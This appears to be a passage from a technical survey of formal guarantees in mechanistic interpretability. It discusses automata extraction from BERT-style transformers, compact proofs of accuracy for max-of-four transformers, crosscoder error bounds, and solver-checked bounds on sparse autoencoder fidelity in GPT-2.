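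People who label features by looking at the texts that activate them would probably miss absence rules, since those texts rarely contain the suppressing word. But the extracted rules are descriptions tested on samples, and no solver has checked them. They also don't directly show which word GPT-2 will predict. In the first layer, an input feature corresponds to particular tokens, but from the second layer on, the MLPs have altered the lists. Translating a rule from a later layer into tokens means ignoring the MLPs, which leaves the rule incomplete.

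### Automata by way of a recurrent network

A transformer processes all the symbols of a string together and has no state that it updates one symbol at a time. Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, therefore trained a recurrent network to reproduce the transformer's answers and the final vector from which the transformer computes them. They then extracted an automaton from the recurrent network using L* and the method of Weiss and colleagues.

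Their transformers were variants of BERT that represented each token with only 32 numbers, and they trained them on 16 regular languages. On eight languages, the transformer made no errors on the sample strings and the automaton agreed with it on all of them. On three others, which the transformer had learned less well, fidelity was between 95% and 99%.

The transformer failed to learn the other five languages, with an accuracy of about 50%. It could easily recognise binary numbers divisible by 2 or 4, which requires checking only the last one or two digits, but not those divisible by 3 or 5, which requires checking every digit. For four of the five languages it failed to learn, the automaton's fidelity was between 69% and 76%, which Zhang and colleagues consider much better than chance. However, a transformer that has learned nothing may give the same answer for most strings, and an automaton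 that always gave that answer could then score just as well.

The figures for the fifth language, parity, are hard to explain. The recurrent network agreed with the transformer on only 49.9% of strings, yet the automaton extracted from it agreed with the transformer on 99.6%. If both figures come from the same strings, the automaton matched the recurrent network on only about half of them. Either one of the figures is wrong, or the extraction failed to reproduce the recurrent network and happened to produce an automaton that matched the transformer.

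For languages that the transformer had not learned well, the extracted automata had around 30 states, whereas the correct automata mostly have fewer than ten. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that transformers memorise common patterns instead of learning the rule. But on divisibility by 3, the recurrent network matched the transformer on only 65% of strings, so the extra states may describe the recurrent network rather than the transformer. L* queried only the recurrent network, so even the method's counterexamples need to be checked on the transformer. Like the rules for attention features, the extracted automata describe regularities that were tested on samples.

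### Shorter proofs from a known mechanism

Understanding how a transformer computes its answers should make it easier to prove things about it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* on 151 transformers trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model had one layer, one attention head, no MLP and 8,320 weights. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

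Each proof consists of a program and a theorem. The program computes a number from the model's weights, and the theorem states that, for any model of this design, this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of operations the program needs. The simplest program runs the model on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations. Adding a fifth number to the input would multiply the work by more than 64.

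Shorter proofs use the mechanism the researchers found in the model's weights. The attention head attends more to larger numbers, regardless of position, and copies the numbers it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4. For the input 5, 9, 3, 8, the 9 gets about 77% of the attention, the 8 gets 22%, and the 5 and 3 share less than 1%, so the model outputs 9.

The head's output is a weighted average, so a mixture of 5 and 3 can't push the model further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two could alone. Gross and colleagues proved that the model is right on 5, 9, 3, 8 if it is right on every sequence that keeps the same largest and last numbers and takes at most one other number from the input, such as 5, 9, 5, 8 and 3, 9, 3, 8. The program then checks combinations of three numbers instead of four, which takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times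 fewer than before. The proved accuracy falls to 95.3%, because whenever the model fails on a simplified sequence, the program counts every input that depends on that sequence as an error, even inputs the model gets right.

To shorten the proof further, the program has to avoid listing combinations of three numbers. The head's weights hardly depend on the last number in the input, so the program can treat all sufficiently small numbers as one group and assume the worst case for what the head copies from them. The table shows average results for the 151 models.

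| What the proof does | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Checks combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Checks combinations of two numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without separating averages | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ because of how the program adds up worst cases. Suppose an output score is the sum of two parts that both depend on the same number y. If y = 1, the first part is 0 and the second is 10 or 11. If y = 2, the first part is 10 and the second is 0 or 1. The sum is never below 10, but adding the lowest value of each part gives a useless bound of 0, because the two minima occur at different values of y. The program can instead move the second part's average, which is 10.5 when y = 1 and 0.5 when y = 2, into the first part. The first part is then 10.5 in both cases, the remainder of the second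 is at least −0.5, and the bound is 10. Knowing where this will help requires knowing which parts of the model vary with which numbers.

### Why leftovers weaken the bound

A description of a mechanism always leaves something out, and a proof has to assume that the omitted parts cause the largest possible error. The table of attention scores in these models consists almost entirely of one pattern, "larger numbers get higher scores", which is about 620 times as strong as the next. But the model computes this table by multiplying several smaller weight tables. When Gross and colleagues simplified each smaller table separately and assumed that the omitted parts combined in the most damaging way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became useless.

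If 100 leftover errors each shift a result by 0.1 in a random direction, they mostly cancel and the total is typically about 1. If they all point the same way, the total is 10, and the proof has to allow for this unless there is a reason they must cancel. A deep network passes such errors through many layers, and the allowance can grow at each one. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors stay small in practice.

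The proved accuracy depends heavily on how the program bounds the remainder left by its simplifications. The last number can also affect the output directly, without going through the head, although this effect is small. When the program simplified this direct effect and bounded the remainder crudely, the proved accuracy was 0.0003%. A more careful bound on the remainder raised it to 63.3%. The accuracy bounds also tended to be higher in models whose attention scores were closer to a single pattern, even when the proofs were equally long.

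All these bounds provably hold for the original models. But a user can't tell from a bound of 95.3% alone whether the answer to a particular input is right, as they could from a rule.

### Attempts on larger models

In the AXRP interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross describes interpretability research as compressing explanations of large models. Proofs can then be used to grade the explanations, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) discusses. A good explanation should give a tight bound with a short proof. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied this approach to networks trained on group operations, such as addition on a clock face. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that a more detailed explanation in that work gave a tighter bound without lengthening the proof.

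That later paper tries to remove the need for people to write a new proof for every model. It uses a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but describes all the layers with one set of features. If the features describe layer l − 1 with an error of at most ε, their error at layer l is at most

K × ε + r,

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference and r is the new error the layer introduces. Starting with an error of 0.01, four layers that each magnify differences threefold could turn it into 0.81, even if r were always zero.

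The researchers worked mainly with TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. They obtained informative bounds for single MLP layers but not for the whole model. Part of the error arises because several features affect the same neuron, so the proof can't treat them separately. Penalising this during the crosscoder's training raised the strongest feature's share of the total effect on a neuron from 30% to 60%, and the crosscoder still rebuilt the model's activations almost as well. This should make proofs easier, but the errors are still too large for a useful bound on the model's performance.

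Other researchers prove statements about parts of a network. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a way to find circuits, the subnetworks responsible for a particular behaviour, with guarantees that hold for continuous ranges of inputs instead of samples. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) note that this work deals with image models, and they bring formal guarantees to language models. They ask how closely sparse autoencoders and transcoders match the model they describe. A transcoder is a network with sparse features that reproduces the output of an MLP.

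They first tested how stable the features are in five language models, the largest with about 2 billion weights. After they replaced one word with a synonym, between 8 and 17 of the 20 strongest features typically remained in the worst layer, depending on the model and the type of feature network. When another language model rephrased the whole sentence, between 2 and 11 remained. In one example, a change of wording replaced features about growing a pathogen with features about workplace culture, which could mislead someone who uses features to screen dangerous requests. Some of the instability may come from the language models themselves. GPT-2 changed its predicted next word in 21% of the cases where only one word had changed.

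Ladner and Althoff then used a solver to bound the mismatch at each layer. The solver proves that, for every point in a region around a sentence and its variants, each number in the feature network's output is within δ of the model's. At layer 1 of GPT-2, they proved a δ below 1 for the autoencoder, which is about as large as the changes that the synonyms cause in the model. The bounds were worse in later layers. Attacks also found larger mismatches there, so the solver's weakness doesn't fully explain the worse bounds.

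Retraining the layer 6 autoencoder to suit the proof reduced δ by about 90%. Even so, the solver could guarantee for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that they would stay among the strongest when the wording changed.

Each of these proofs covers a single layer. Ladner and Althoff drew each layer's region around recorded examples, so a variant of a sentence could leave those regions as it passes through the model. To link the layers, they would have to prove that every output from one layer's region falls inside the next layer's region. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the region is still about five times too small for that.
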